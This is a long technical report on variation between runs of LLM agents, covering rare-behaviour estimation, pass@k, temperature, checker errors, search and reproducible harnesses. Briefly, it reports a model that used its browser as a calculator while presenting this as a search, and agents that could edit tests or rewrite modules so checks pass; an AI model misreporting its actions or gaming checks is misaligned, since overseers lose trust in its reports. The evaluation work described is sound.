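An agent that deletes a customer's files once in 1,000 runs could still have an excellent benchmark score. If a behaviour happens with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a rate of 1%, you need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

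By the same formula, if a behaviour never appears in n runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. If it never appeared in ten full passes through SWE-bench Verified, a total of 5,000 attempts, the limit would be 0.06%. The exact formula is better for very small samples, and gives a limit of 26% when the behaviour is absent from ten runs. A single sighting doesn't give a precise rate either, since one in 300 runs is consistent with anything from about 0.01% to 1.8%.

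Single greedy runs are especially bad at finding rare behaviour. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. They took one greedy answer to each request, then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
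|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A second model judged whether each answer was harmful. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of the requests as having produced harm even if every answer were safe. Still, the share of requests that produced harm rises enough with repeated sampling that a single safe answer is weak evidence of safety.

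Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate these rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. For example, if each harmful answer is 200 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as 1/200 of an answer. If 10 of 500 samples are harmful, the estimated rate is (10/200)/500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer.

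This method, called importance sampling, requires a model you run yourself, because you need to change its internals and read its token probabilities. It's also harder to apply to agents, because the correction multiplies a ratio of probabilities over every token, and in a long trajectory a few runs could dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues limit this by mixing the two models or by switching back to the original model partway through an answer, but their tests used single answers rather than agent runs.

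Prompts vary as well as outputs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test prompt is to cause a harmful output, then measure how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. They can use the growth between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 100,000. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The fit uses only the ten riskiest prompts, so one unusual prompt can change it a lot. The forecasts also assume that real users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test.

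*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a method that can estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs with as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's internals. The method first finds the most extreme 10% of results, such as the longest answers. It then generates prompts similar to those that produced them, keeps the most extreme 10% of the new results, and repeats. Three stages are enough to reach a behaviour with a probability of 0.1³, or one in 1,000.

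The stages need a score that rises gradually towards the bad behaviour. Answer length works well, but whether an agent deletes the production database is a yes-or-no outcome with no intermediate scores. The rates also apply only to the artificial prompts that the method generates, and Eshra and colleagues say the rates don't estimate how often users would see the behaviour.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) uses real conversations to estimate how often an unreleased model will give undesired responses in actual use. OpenAI removes the old model's last response, generates a new one with the unreleased model and counts the undesired responses. Its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that GPT-5.4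 misused its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search 35.2 times per 100,000 responses, compared with a forecast of 1.7. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live system.

OpenAI couldn't safely let an unreleased coding agent act on live systems, so it used another model to imitate the tools. The imitator had the original run, a copy of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. When a model was shown a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real, it chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the imitator had none of these aids. The aids make agent tests more realistic, but sample size still limits what the tests can measure. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Its test of coding agents used about 120,000 trajectories,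 so a behaviour that appeared in none of them could still plausibly occur in one in 40,000.

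## When variation between runs finds better solutions

Agents with the same pass@1 can gain very different amounts from retries. The table shows the share of tasks solved at least once by three agents that each have a pass@1 of 30%:

| Attempts | 30% chance on every task | 60% chance on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | Certain on 30% of tasks, 0% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
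| 2 | 51% | 42% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 49.5% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% | 30% |

These figures come from the formula used earlier for rare behaviours, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is now the chance that an attempt succeeds and k is the number of attempts. An agent with a 30% chance on every task solves 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%, of the tasks within five attempts. An agent with a 60% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest solves half of 1 − 0.4^5, or 49.5%. More attempts can't take it past 50%, because retries help only on tasks where success is possible but not certain.

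A second attempt raises the chance of solving a task by p(1 − p), because it helps only when the first fails and the second succeeds. That is 25 percentage points when p is 0.5 and 9 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. The average of p(1 − p) over all tasks is W, the run-to-run variance from the previous section. DeepSWE's W on R2E-Gym was about 0.113, so a second attempt should add about 11 points to its 34.4% success rate.

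Benchmarks contain many tasks that a given agent almost never solves. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed published answers by Llama 3 8B to 128 mathematics problems. The model was right 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the problems.

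A right answer that almost never appears in a single attempt can still appear over a very large number of attempts. Brown and colleagues (2024) showed that the share of problems with at least one right answer keeps growing over thousands of attempts, reaching 98% in this case.

Using a second model for some of the attempts helps less than you might expect, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found that mixing Llama 3 8B with Gemma 7B added 1.6 points, whereas it would have added about 5 if their failures had been independent. All 175 agent systems in the study failed on the same 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

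Retries can help at temperature 0 too. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, Devstral 2 with greedy decoding on R2E-Gym gained the most from five attempts, with its success rate rising from 35.4% to 60.3%. Greedy retries help only because ordinary servers and tools behave differently between runs. With deterministic inference and a frozen environment, all five attempts would be identical.

### Does sampling make a single attempt better?

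Temperature can also change how good each attempt is. Bjarnason and colleagues also compared average scores at the recommended temperatures with those from greedy decoding:

| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 20.4% |
| DeepSWE, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 22.3% |
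| Devstral 2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 63.8% |
| Devstral 2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% | 35.4% |

DeepSWE lost 11 points on one harness and 15 on the other, while Devstral 2 showed no significant difference. The paper concludes that random exploration makes DeepSWE better at solving problems.

The Devstral 2 result is weak evidence that temperature doesn't matter for that model, because 0.2 is so close to 0. In the first section's example, `rg` had a 67% probability at temperature 1. At 0.2 it would have 99.3%, so the agent would almost always choose it. The test doesn't show how Devstral 2 would do at temperature 1.

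DeepSWE's training may explain part of its drop at temperature 0. Agentica's *DeepSWE Preview* reports training the model from Qwen3-32B using only reinforcement learning, and recommends temperature 1. That training improves how the model behaves when sampled, so greedy decoding may take it into situations it rarely met in training. On R2E-Gym, DeepSWE beat Qwen3-32B by 10.5 points at the recommended temperatures but trailed it by 3 points at temperature 0. On nano-agent, however, DeepSWE still led by 4 points at temperature 0.

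Greedy decoding can also trap a reasoning model in a loop. The Qwen3-32B page on Hugging Face warns against greedy decoding because it can cause "endless repetitions". *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models on competition mathematics problems and counted an answer as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. At temperature 0, the small model OpenThinker3 1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model it had learned from. The small model also looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

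One proposed cause is that a model can learn an easy, useless step better than a hard, useful one. Suppose a teacher model takes the right next step of a proof 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the student model can't distinguish the right step from four other plausible ones, it splits the 70% evenly among the five, giving each a probability of 14%, and gives restating the fact 30%. Greedy decoding then restates the fact every time. Sampling takes the right step about one time in seven, so the model can eventually continue the proof.

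Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap, because the student still gives the right step too little probability and writes much longer answers than its teacher. Looping alone also doesn't explain the SWE-bench results well, since Qwen3-32B comes with the warning against greedy decoding but lost only 1.6 points. Counting loops in DeepSWE's greedy trajectories would show how much of the drop comes from looping.

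Greedy decoding may also make an agent less likely to finish. *Scrouting* (2026) describes an agent that searches a codebase for files relevant to a task. On 450 tasks, the agent scored 0.110 with greedy decoding and 0.306 at temperature 0.9. The files it returned were slightly worse at the higher temperature, but it returned an answer on 72% of tasks instead of 21%.

Some models are less sensitive to temperature. In *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67.0% on code-reasoning questions at temperature 0 and 68.0% at temperature 1.

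Raising the temperature well above 1 usually ruins an agent. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents based on Qwen3.5 9B on 100 SWE-bench issues. At temperature 1, the agents solved 33 to 37 issues, depending on the sampling method. At temperature 2, agents using top_p or top_k solved none, because their commands turned into garbled text within a few turns. In one example, the number of tokens that top_p allowed rose from 4 to 51,845.

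A rule called top-nσ avoids this by keeping only tokens whose scores are within a set number of standard deviations of the highest score. Dividing all the scores by the temperature shrinks the gaps and the standard deviation equally, so the same tokens qualify at any temperature. The agent solved 51 issues with it at temperature 2. But the rule usually leaves only one token, so it makes high temperatures safe mainly by removing most of the randomness. In a test with longer runs, it scored 52% at temperatures of both 1.0 and 1.5.

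### How checker errors limit retries

A pass@k score counts a task as solved if any of k attempts is right, but a user needs one answer, so a checker has to choose among the attempts. Suppose 20% of attempts are right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts the 20 right answers and 4 of the 80 wrong ones. An accepted answer is therefore right 20/24, or 83%, of the time, however many attempts the agent makes.

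Iyengar gives a formula for the chance that the agent submits a right answer after N attempts, if it picks at random from those the checker accepts:

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the probability that an attempt is right and accepted, and s is the probability that it is accepted at all. In the example, a is 0.20 and s is 0.24:

| Attempts | Perfect checker | Checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers |
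|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 62% |
| 10 | 89% | 78% |
| 50 | 100% | 83% |

The faulty checker does little harm at first, so a test with five attempts could easily miss the problem.

The limit is much lower on hard tasks. If only 2% of attempts are right, the same checker accepts 2 right answers and 4.9 wrong ones per 100 attempts, so an accepted answer is right 29% of the time. An answer that took many attempts is therefore less likely to be right. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 60% success rate and half have 2%. An answer accepted on the first attempt is right 90% of the time, but one first accepted on the tenth attempt is right 29% of the time, because by then the task is almost certainly a hard one.

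*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in practice. When human experts rechecked accepted answers to mathematics problems, the answers that had needed more attempts were more often wrong. Model judges underestimated the problem.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They gave the agent 1 point for a right answer, deducted points for a wrong answer that passed the tests, and gave 0 if no attempt passed. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often below 10 and sometimes zero.

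Every extra attempt brings another chance of accepting a wrong answer. If accepted answers are right with probability q, submitting one is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer, as a multiple of the value of a right one, is below q/(1 − q). That limit is about 5 when q is 83%, but only about 0.4 when q is 29%.

### Four kinds of checker

| Checker | Main weakness | A measured result |
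|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Misses bugs that no test covers | About 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed HumanEval's original tests |
| Proof checker | Needs a formal statement of the problem | Never accepts an invalid proof |
| Majority vote | Chooses a wrong answer if it is the most common | About 43% right, when 98% of problems had a right answer among the samples |
| Model judge | Different judges make the same mistakes | At least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers |

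Iyengar checked programs that passed HumanEval's original tests against a more thorough set. Wrong programs from stronger models passed the original tests more often, with rates ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produce more false passes. Both findings can be true because Iyengar measured false passes as a share of wrong programs, while Stroebl and colleagues measured them as a share of passing programs. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

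Adding more tests won't necessarily help select a correct program if a model writes the tests. *Verification Trap* (2026) looked at coding tasks that rest on a false premise, for which a model had produced 64 candidate programs. It measured how often selection with model-written tests picked a wrong program when a correct one was available. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 made no difference on one benchmark and reduced these mistakes by less than 3 points on another. The tests probably share the false premise, so adding more would repeat the same error.

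A proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof, so false acceptances don't limit the benefit of extra attempts. It may reject a valid proof because it runs out of time, but another attempt can make up for that. If 2% of attempts are valid and the checker times out on half of those, 300 attempts still have a 95% chance of producing an accepted proof. The remaining risk is that the formal statement is wrong, because the checker also accepts a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

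**Majority vote.** A harness can also run several attempts and choose the most common final answer. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) credits this method, called self-consistency, to Wang and colleagues (2023). It needs no separate checker, but it works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and six wrong answers come up 10% each, the right answer almost always wins with enough votes. But if the right answer comes up 30% of the time and one wrong answer comes up 35%, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

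That is why voting in Brown and colleagues' data levelled off at 43%, even though thousands of samples almost always included a right answer. Voting also suits short answers better than agent work, because two correct patches seldom have identical text and a harness would have to compare what they do.

Taking a majority vote over several calls to a model judge helps on some tasks but not others. Iyengar compared one call with a majority of nine, using answers from Llama 3.1 70B. On MATH-500, using nine calls raised the acceptance rate for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised it for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the share of problems solved hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, nine calls added 4.8 points with 64 attempts per question. Extra calls raise the limit on the share of problems solved only if they increase the acceptance rate for right answers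 by a larger factor than the rate for wrong answers.

A judge can lower an agent's score. On SWE-bench Verified, one agent solved 32.5% of issues in a single attempt. When a judge had to approve each patch with at least 50% confidence, its score fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt.

Combining checkers can recover much of the gain available from multiple attempts. DeepSWE's reported score on SWE-bench Verified is 42.2% with a single attempt. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) reports that at least one of 16 attempts was right on 71.0% of tasks, and that a combination of tests and a model judge picked a right one on 59%. That is a little over half of the possible improvement over a single attempt. Agentica reports 57.9% with eight attempts, so the second eight attempts added only about one point.

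### Different plans help more than different wording

The calculations so far assume that attempts are independent for a task of known difficulty, but attempts that follow the same plan can fail together. Suppose any given plan has a 50% chance of suiting a task, and an agent succeeds 60% of the time with a suitable plan and never with an unsuitable one. Its pass@1 is then 30%, whether it reuses one plan or changes plans between attempts. Five attempts with the same plan solve 49.5% of tasks (second column of this section's first table), while five attempts with different plans, each with its own 50% chance of being suitable, solve 83% (first column).

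Real plans aren't fully independent, so the actual gain will be smaller. Random sampling often doesn't change the plan at all. Two runs can word their reasoning differently and still write the same program. *PRISM* (2026) cites several studies in which repeated solution patterns limited the gain from extra samples.

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents build better machine learning models when their plans are more diverse. The study ran agents on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle, and measured how often their results would have earned a medal. Each agent began by proposing up to five ideas, and the study measured the diversity of those ideas by the kinds of model the agent planned to train.

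Across 11,000 trajectories, agents with more diverse ideas won more medals. The better models planned an average of 3.5 different architectures in their first five ideas, and the weaker ones planned 2.8. This doesn't show that diversity caused the better results, since a stronger model could be better both at producing varied ideas and at winning medals.

They therefore ran a controlled test with DeepSeek R1 in two harnesses, on 22 competitions with ten seeds each. All agents saw their earlier ideas, but the normal prompt asked for different approaches and a mix of simple and complex ones, while the modified prompt asked for similar ideas. With the modified prompt, the share of tasks with at most two architectures rose from 40% to 70%, and the medal rate fell by 6.9 points in one harness and 8.4 in the other.

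About half of that loss came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. The low-diversity agents kept trying to train a model called T5 and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes made the same mistake, but they had other ideas to try. In those competitions, diversity helped mainly by making the agent more likely to try something it could build.

The test shows that asking for similar ideas is harmful, but not that an ordinary agent would improve with more diversity. The modified prompt also dropped the instruction to vary complexity, which may have had its own effect. Audran-Reiss and colleagues acknowledge that changing a prompt can have hard-to-trace side effects.

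Removing all the diversity instructions and varying only the temperature didn't change the medal rate, which suggests that the way to get different plans is to ask for them.

### Asking for several distinct answers

Now that some providers ignore or reject temperature, the prompt is often the only control over diversity that a harness has left. The simplest method is to get a list of plans in one call, then give each plan to a separate run:

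```
plans = model("List 5 ways to solve this task that differ in their
               main idea. Say what would make each one fail.")
attempts = []
for plan in plans:
    attempts.append(run_agent(copy_of(environment), task, plan))
return best_accepted(attempts, checker)
```

For a slow web page, the plans might be to add a database index, rewrite the query, cache the result or load less data. Listing them in one call helps the model avoid repeats because its earlier suggestions are in the context. Five separate calls might all suggest adding an index.

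In verbalized sampling, the model lists several answers with a probability for each, and the harness draws one at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that people who rate model outputs prefer familiar text, so training on their ratings makes models repeat typical answers. Asking for a whole distribution avoids this problem. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did no better overall than asking for many answers without probabilities. With up to 100 answers per question, asking for probabilities raised Llama 8B's coverage of the possible answers from 92.4% to 93.8% and lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8% to 87.2%.

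The harness should make random choices with a random number generator rather than leave them to the model. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) includes an example in which a model gave the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the intended distribution. Similarly, a model that can list five plans with sensible probabilities may still pick the same one nearly every time. A random number generator will follow those probabilities, and reusing its seed reproduces the choice.

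Giving each run a different role or constraint also helps. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, found that using varied personas and functional constraints made the ideas significantly more diverse. When an agent repeatedly revised its ideas to make them bolder, they became much more alike. People working without AI still produced the most diverse ideas.

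### Evolutionary search

Independent attempts throw away whatever a failed attempt got right. Evolutionary search keeps the best results and asks the model to improve them. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes as a loop:

1. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs.
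2. The system picks earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model proposes a change to the code.
4. The system compiles the new program and the evaluator scores it.
5. The best correct programs go back into the database.

Keeping partial progress can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a faster program needs three separate changes, and each attempt has a 10% chance of finding any particular one. The chance of finding all three in one attempt is 0.1%, so it takes 1,000 attempts on average. If the system looks for one change at a time and keeps each one it finds, it needs about 30. This works only if each change raises the score. If the program is no faster until all three are in place, the score won't show that the first was worth keeping.

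Always improving the current best program would soon fill the database with near copies. AlphaEvolve can avoid this with islands, which are populations that develop independently, or with MAP-Elites. MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by features such as length and complexity and keeps the best one in each cell. A short program can then survive even if a longer one scores higher, and it may later lead to a program better than both.

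Mathematical constructions suit this method because a program can check them exactly. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source program inspired by AlphaEvolve, to look for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible and no forbidden pattern. The search can use any amount of randomness because anyone can verify a grid without knowing how the search found it.

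Several successors to AlphaEvolve have appeared since its launch in 2025. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) lists CodeEvolve, an open-source system for discovering algorithms, and KernelFoundry, which optimises GPU code, both from March 2026. *AgenticEvolve* (October 2026) replaces the single model call with persistent agents that design and run their own experiments. Each candidate comes from a whole agent run, so all the sources of variation described in this report apply to every step of the search.

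More elaborate search doesn't always find better solutions. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* compared greedy, tree-based and evolutionary search on MLE-bench, and found that performance depended heavily on which search method was paired with which operations for changing a solution.

### When variation makes things worse

Retries are dangerous when an attempt makes a change that nobody can undo. If each run has a 1% chance of deleting the wrong customer's records, ten runs have a 9.6% chance of doing so at least once, and choosing the best run afterwards doesn't restore the records. Five attempts at a refund could also issue five refunds. The harness should run attempts in separate copies of the environment and apply only the changes from the attempt it accepts. If the environment can't be copied, as with a live phone call, the agent should get only one attempt.

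*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) warns that a different way of doing a task may be risky or expensive even when it passes the checker. For example, an agent could fix a failing test by rewriting a module that ten other programs depend on, and the tests for the original module would still pass even if the rewrite broke those programs.

Variation also has no benefit when only one procedure is allowed. If a bank requires an identity check before every payment, a run that pays without the check has broken the rule. The score to use here is pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, and variation can only lower it. The harness should enforce the order of steps in code and let the model vary only things that don't matter, such as the wording of its reply.

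Extra attempts are wasted without a usable checker. If the harness picks one of five attempts at random, its expected score is still pass@1, but it uses five times the compute. A usable checker is often missing for reports, plans and other work where mistakes are as hard to spot as to avoid.

Cost can rule out retries even with a perfect checker. Suppose the agent makes up to five attempts and stops at the first success:

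| | 30% chance on every task | 60% on half, 0% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per task | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Tasks solved | 83% | 49.5% |
| Attempts per solved task | 3.3 | 6.7 |

The second agent costs twice as much per solved task because it uses all five attempts on every task it can't solve. Still, in Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping at the first accepted answer used 5% to 25% less computation than making a fixed number of attempts, with about the same success rate.

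The money might also be better spent on one attempt by a stronger model. Stroebl and colleagues note that if a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted answers, no number of retries will make the weak model as accurate. On Iyengar's mathematics problems, however, always buying the strongest model scored about 12 points below the best allocation on average, because small budgets didn't cover even one attempt.

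The best setup depends on the tasks, the models and the checker, so a small pilot is worth running first. Iyengar ran 32 attempts at each task in a set with known answers to estimate how success varied between tasks and how often the checker was wrong. Choosing the number of attempts, models and checks from such a pilot came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight on new tasks, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case.

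## Building one harness that can both explore and repeat

Finding solutions takes attempts that differ, while debugging takes a run that repeats. A team could build a separate harness for each, but then a bug in one program might not exist in the other. One harness can do both jobs if every boundary goes through a single function and a mode setting determines where that function gets its answer:

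```
def cross(request, live_call):
    if mode.use_log(request):
        answer = old_log.find(request)     # stop if nothing matches
    else:
        answer = live_call(request)
    new_log.append(request, answer)
    return answer
```

The code that builds prompts, parses outputs and runs the loop is then the same in every mode.

### Four modes

| Mode | Fixes | Varies | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
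| Exploration | Starting snapshot, tests | Seed and plan of each attempt | All attempts, including failures |
| Scoring | Tasks, settings, number of attempts, list of seeds | Seed of each attempt | Every outcome, with time-outs marked |
| Debugging | Every answer before the cut point | The part under test, and seeds after the cut | Unmatched requests and new results |
| Production | Permissions, required steps, final check | The model's route between those steps | Every boundary, plus approvals |

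In exploration, the snapshot and tests stay fixed so that every attempt faces the same task, and the agent must not be able to edit the tests. Mandl and colleagues describe an agent that adds a check on bank account numbers to a payment service. Before the run, the team sets seven conditions, including that all existing tests pass, that the agent adds no unapproved library and that the acceptance tests stay unchanged. One run passes, a second fails because it uses an unapproved library, and a third passes with different code. The conditions don't cover lowercase letters in account numbers, so two accepted versions could still handle them differently.

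The harness scores the agent with its production settings, because changing them would mean testing a different agent. Choosing the seeds and the number of attempts in advance prevents anyone from stopping after a lucky run. The harness marks time-outs in the log because a slow server and a wrong answer need different fixes.

For debugging, the harness uses cut-point replay with new seeds after the cut, as in the stock agent's case. It logs unmatched requests because they show where the new run diverged from the old one.

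Mandl and colleagues recommend giving agents in production more freedom when their results are easier to check and undo. If both are easy, the agent can work freely until an automatic check accepts or rejects the result. If a mistake would be hard to spot and impossible to undo, they recommend human approval or no model at all. They haven't tested these guidelines. Existing products put the check in different places. Claude Code checks individual actions, while GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works in an isolated branch and can't merge its own changes. A production harness has to log every boundary from the start, because a failure can't be recorded after it has happened.

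### Seeds that don't depend on timing

Suppose eight attempts run in parallel and take their seeds from one shared generator. The attempt that asks first gets the first number, so a slow network connection can swap the seeds of two attempts. The harness can avoid this by calculating each seed from the call's place in the experiment:

```
seed = first_32_bits(sha256(json([master, task, attempt, step, retry])))
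```

Attempt 3 at task 17 then uses the same seed at step 5 whether it runs first, last or alone. Each part of the list has a purpose:

- **Master seed:** changing it gives a whole new set of attempts. Kern (2021), in *SeedSequence.spawn()*, a message to the mailing list of the numerical library NumPy, gives this as the reason not to hash a job's name alone.
- **Task and attempt:** these give each attempt its own draws.
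- **Step:** an extra draw at step 4 doesn't shift the draws at step 5.
- **Retry:** this number goes up when the harness rejects an output it can't parse. With the old seed, a deterministic server would return the same unusable output again. After a network failure, the harness should resend the request with the old seed.

Adding the attempt number to the master seed is simpler but unsafe. With a master seed of 1000, eight attempts would use seeds 1000 to 1007. If someone repeats the experiment with a master seed of 1001, the attempts use seeds 1001 to 1008, seven of which were already used. NumPy's *Parallel random number generation* warns against this because people often change a seed by only one or two between experiments.

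verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning, derives its seeds by addition. According to Hu, Huang and colleagues, in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, its deterministic mode adds the number of the server copy handling a request to a base seed. By that description, a request's seed changes if it goes to a different copy, and two requests with the same prompt on the same copy would get the same answer.

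Hu and colleagues report that verl can't repeat multi-turn agent runs bit for bit. Tool calls take a different amount of time in each run, so requests reach the server in a different order, which they consider inherent to such agents. But arrival order matters only if the seed or the arithmetic depends on it. Calculating each seed from the task, attempt and step makes it independent of arrival order, and a server that is deterministic in Qin and colleagues' sense does the same for the arithmetic. Each attempt still needs its own copy of the environment.

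### When the model accepts no seed

Most current hosted models don't accept a usable seed, so the harness has to log every output. It can then replay a run from the log, but nobody can regenerate the run by calling the model again.

The harness should save each model reply before acting on it. Suppose it crashes at step 20, after the model has replied but before the reply reaches the log. The harness can replay the first 19 steps, but the model will probably write a different twentieth reply. If the harness had already acted on the lost reply, for example by sending an email, it might send a second one after the new reply.

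The master seed is still useful for choices the harness makes itself, such as task order or which plan each attempt gets. Rerunning the experiment with the same master seed repeats those choices but samples the model's behaviour again.

### Explore first, then freeze what worked

When the same kind of task keeps coming back, a team can let the agent find a method once and then reuse it. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Get Experience from Practice*, propose a system for this called AgentRR, which is different from the debugging tool agentrr. "Replay" also has a different meaning here. AgentRR repeats successful actions on live systems with new data, whereas a full replay takes old results from a log. It works in four steps:

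1. **Record.** A person or a capable model does the task while AgentRR logs each action and the state of the screen.
2. **Summarise.** AgentRR checks that the recording runs again. It then produces a script with variables in place of details such as dates, and a more general plan in words.
3. **Add checks.** Each script or plan gets check functions, which block actions that break a condition, such as paying before the user has confirmed.
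4. **Replay.** AgentRR runs the script if the application looks the same as before. If the script doesn't fit, a model works from the plan instead.

Feng and colleagues test AgentRR only in a case study of a web form. A user recorded two ways of filling it in and entered the date before the gate both times, so the check function blocks entering the gate first, although the form allows it. This is cautious, but it treats an untried order as if it were unsafe. They report that OpenAI's computer-using agent worked on the form for about three minutes without completing it, but they give no success rate for AgentRR.

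*Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the LOOP Skill Engine, which freezes tasks that run on a schedule. Suppose an agent has to add Beijing's weather to a file every 30 minutes. On the first run, a model does the task and LOOP records its tool calls. The recording passes LOOP's checks only if it includes at least one file write, no error messages and no calls to `edit_file`, because that tool searches for existing text that may have changed by the next run.

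If the recording passes, LOOP replaces the values that will change with variables:

```
recorded:  write_file("2026-12-01T09:00 Beijing, sunny, 25C")
template:  write_file("{{current_time}} {{step_2_result}}")
```

LOOP replaces the longest matches first. If it replaced "Beijing" first, the full weather result would no longer match, and every later entry would contain "sunny, 25C". From then on, it runs the list of steps without a model, filling in the current time and the new results.

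If the recording fails a check or takes longer than five minutes, the model keeps doing the task. When a step fails in a later run, however, LOOP logs the error and tries the same step again at the next scheduled time, according to a table by Wang and colleagues. If the weather service moved to a new address, the task would fail every 30 minutes until someone noticed. The table contradicts their statement that LOOP falls back to the model at every point of failure.

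### What LOOP's 99% figures measure

The paper's title claims 99% success and a 99% reduction in tokens. The token figure is a calculation that assumes an ordinary run uses 500 tokens and the recording uses 1,050. A task that runs every 30 minutes would ordinarily use 720,000 tokens over 1,440 runs a month, so LOOP saves 99.85%. For a daily task, it saves 93%. The flat 500 tokens is unrealistic for many agents, but the savings would still be large because later runs use no model.

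No experiment supports the success figure. Wang and colleagues multiply the probability that the first run is right by 1 for each later run, which assumes that the tools and the services behind them never change. They replayed one recorded task 100 times, and the tools ran in the same order every time, but a fixed list with no branches guarantees that. The paper does not report checking whether the 100 results were right. The measured gain in speed is more convincing, since the mean time for a weather task fell from 7.8 seconds to 0.9.

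### A test on new cases

*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested frozen methods on cases that weren't in the recordings. The tests used AppWorld, the set of simulated apps in which Liu and Lu found the random login tokens. A model read 46 successful runs and wrote a workflow for each of three kinds of request. The workflows are mostly ordinary code and call a model only for marked steps, such as choosing which available genre the user means.

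| Request | Solved by the agent | Solved by the workflow | Solved by a workflow from one recording | Runs needed to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow artists | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 50 |
| Move an alarm | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 41 |
| Remove songs | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 31 |

The median workflow run was 98 times cheaper and 76 times faster than the median agent run. The last column shows the cost of building the workflow divided by the saving per run. For the artist task, the recordings and the workflow cost $0.110 and each run saved about $0.0022, so the team would recover that cost after 50 runs.

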